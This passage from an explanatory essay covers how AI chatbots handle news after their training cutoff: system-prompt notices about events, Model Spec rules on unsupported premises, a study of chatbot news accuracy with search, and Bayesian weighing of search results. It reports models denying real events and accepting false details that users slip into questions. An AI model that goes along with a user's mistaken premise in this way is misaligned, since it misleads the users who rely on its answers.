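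Anthropic also tells Claude about particular events. The November prompt says that the company suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. It adds that Claude knows of these events only from the notice, and should confirm them and not deny them. Claude would have had no reason, from base rates, to look for a suspension three days after the release, so a notice makes sense. The same prompt came out six days after the midterms and gives none of their results, but Claude could at least work out that the elections had taken place.

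An earlier notice concerned a scheduled change. Willison reports that the prompt for Claude 4.6, like that of an earlier version, included the news of Donald Trump's inauguration. Without it, he says, the model would deny that Trump was president, because of its training cutoff and its knowledge that he had falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the statement for Opus 4.7. The cutoff may be only part of the explanation, since Sonnet 4.6 had a reliable cutoff of August 2025, more than six months after the inauguration. Even though the date of an inauguration is fixed in advance, a model can still deny who took office.

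In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks models to be open about uncertainty and to weigh the risk of acting on incomplete information against the downside of asking for clarification. This is the same kind of comparison as in the cost rule, but it concerns what the user wants rather than what has happened in the world.

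The same version states that how a user phrases a question should not change the facts in the answer, and that a model should not change its position solely to agree with a user. A model may still reasonably give different answers to "Who is prime minister?" and "What will Prime Minister Ruiz do about taxes?", because only the second user has given evidence of a change since the cutoff. It shouldn't give different answers merely because one user sounds more insistent.

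OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update to the Model Spec on 18 August 2026 that clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises" and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The difference between false and unsupported matters for news because every true report of an event after the cutoff lacks support in the training data. A model that treats unsupported premises as false will therefore deny real events.

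### How well search works in practice

Companies advertise search as the remedy for old training data, but their models don't always search. CJR says live search takes computing power and slows the answer, so the platforms use automated routing systems to determine when to search. The companies don't disclose how these work. CJR calls the failure to search for Maduro's capture a product defect and rejects WIRED's description of it as expected behaviour.

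The Tow Center's single repeat of WIRED's question supports that diagnosis but doesn't show how common the problem is. Two days after the raid, far more articles about it were available, and a routing system might also have classified the topic as news more easily.

A much larger study, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured how accurate chatbots are when search is available. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected BBC stories in six languages every day from 9 to 22 February 2026. Gemini 3 Flash turned them into 2,100 multiple-choice questions with five options each. Six chatbots answered every question, giving 12,600 answers. Each question came with the current date, and the chatbots had their normal search tools.

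| Model | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

Although all of these models are older than the current leading models, four of them correctly answered more than nine in ten questions about stories that were usually less than a day old.

Search had the largest effect on accuracy. In a comparison, accuracy was 89% to 97% with search on and 51% to 61% with it off. The models still did surprisingly well without search, since random guessing would give 20%. Some questions concerned old facts that appeared in new stories, such as when a district of Ankara became separate from its neighbour. A model could know those facts from training, and could also rule out some options as implausible.

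Suzgun and colleagues compared 850 pairs of answers from a single day in April. The models were 86.9% accurate when they chose from five options and about 71% accurate when they wrote their own answers. Ordinary users don't supply options, so the lower figure is probably closer to what they get. They also tend to leave out the date, which the study always included.

Most errors occurred because a model failed to find the right page. Of 1,497 errors, 38.8% came from finding nothing useful and 32.7% from using a different source with different details. Only 8.2% (123 cases, or about 1% of all answers) came from a model overriding what it had found with its own reasoning or beliefs. These shares are approximate, because the three language models that assigned the causes all agreed on only 54.5% of the errors.

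The low rate of overriding suggests that models seldom reject news once they have found it. But these questions took the events for granted and asked about their details, so a model had little occasion to deny that an event had happened, as ChatGPT did with Maduro.

The models did much worse when Suzgun and colleagues added subtle errors to questions about real events, like those a user with a poor memory might make. Models that had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions scored 19–70% on these. The most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. The model best at noticing false details caught 80% of them, but another that caught only 59% gave more correct answers because it was better at finding the right source. A model may therefore search for a story without checking every detail in the user's version of it.

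The study can't show whether search works better for scheduled events than for surprises, because its overall scores combine questions about both, such as planned peace talks and a car crash. It also doesn't measure how well chatbots decide when to search, because a dated question about recent news makes the need to search unusually clear.

### Whether search makes the schedule unnecessary

For many questions about the present, a model that can search has little reason to estimate hazards and election odds. A search can find the current prime minister in a few seconds, and a clear report from a reliable site will usually outweigh any base rate. The gap between 51–61% and 89–97% is also far larger than any gain researchers have shown from estimating how long facts last.

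But search isn't always available, because users can turn it off and developers can build products without it. It also works less well for some news. All six models did worst in Hindi, averaging 79% compared with 89–91% in the other languages. They often answered Hindi questions from English pages that gave different figures. Some publishers also block AI companies' software from reading their sites. Claude never cited the BBC in the study, although every question came from a BBC story. Suzgun and colleagues attribute such differences partly to how far companies comply with these restrictions.

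An empty search result is stronger evidence against a claim when the search would probably have found the event if it had happened. If a search would find news of a head of state's death 95% of the time, an empty result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.05 and lowers the probability of the death from 4% to 0.2%. The model can then cite the empty search, which is a much better basis for doubt than having no memory of the death. For the resignation of a deputy minister in a country with little online news, a search might find the story only 40% of the time. An empty result then has a ratio of 0.6 and is only weak evidence against the claim.

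Search results can also conflict. Suppose a model finds a news article that names the favourite as the new prime minister, which has a likelihood ratio of 20, and an undated government page that still names the old one. The model would find such a government page 90% of the time if nothing had changed, and 30% of the time if the favourite had taken over, because nobody had updated it. The page's ratio is therefore one third, and the two sources together have a ratio of 6.7. After an evenly matched election, they raise the claim's probability from 22% to 66%. With no election due, they raise it from 4.5% to only 24%. A model that ignored the election date would reach the same probability in both cases.
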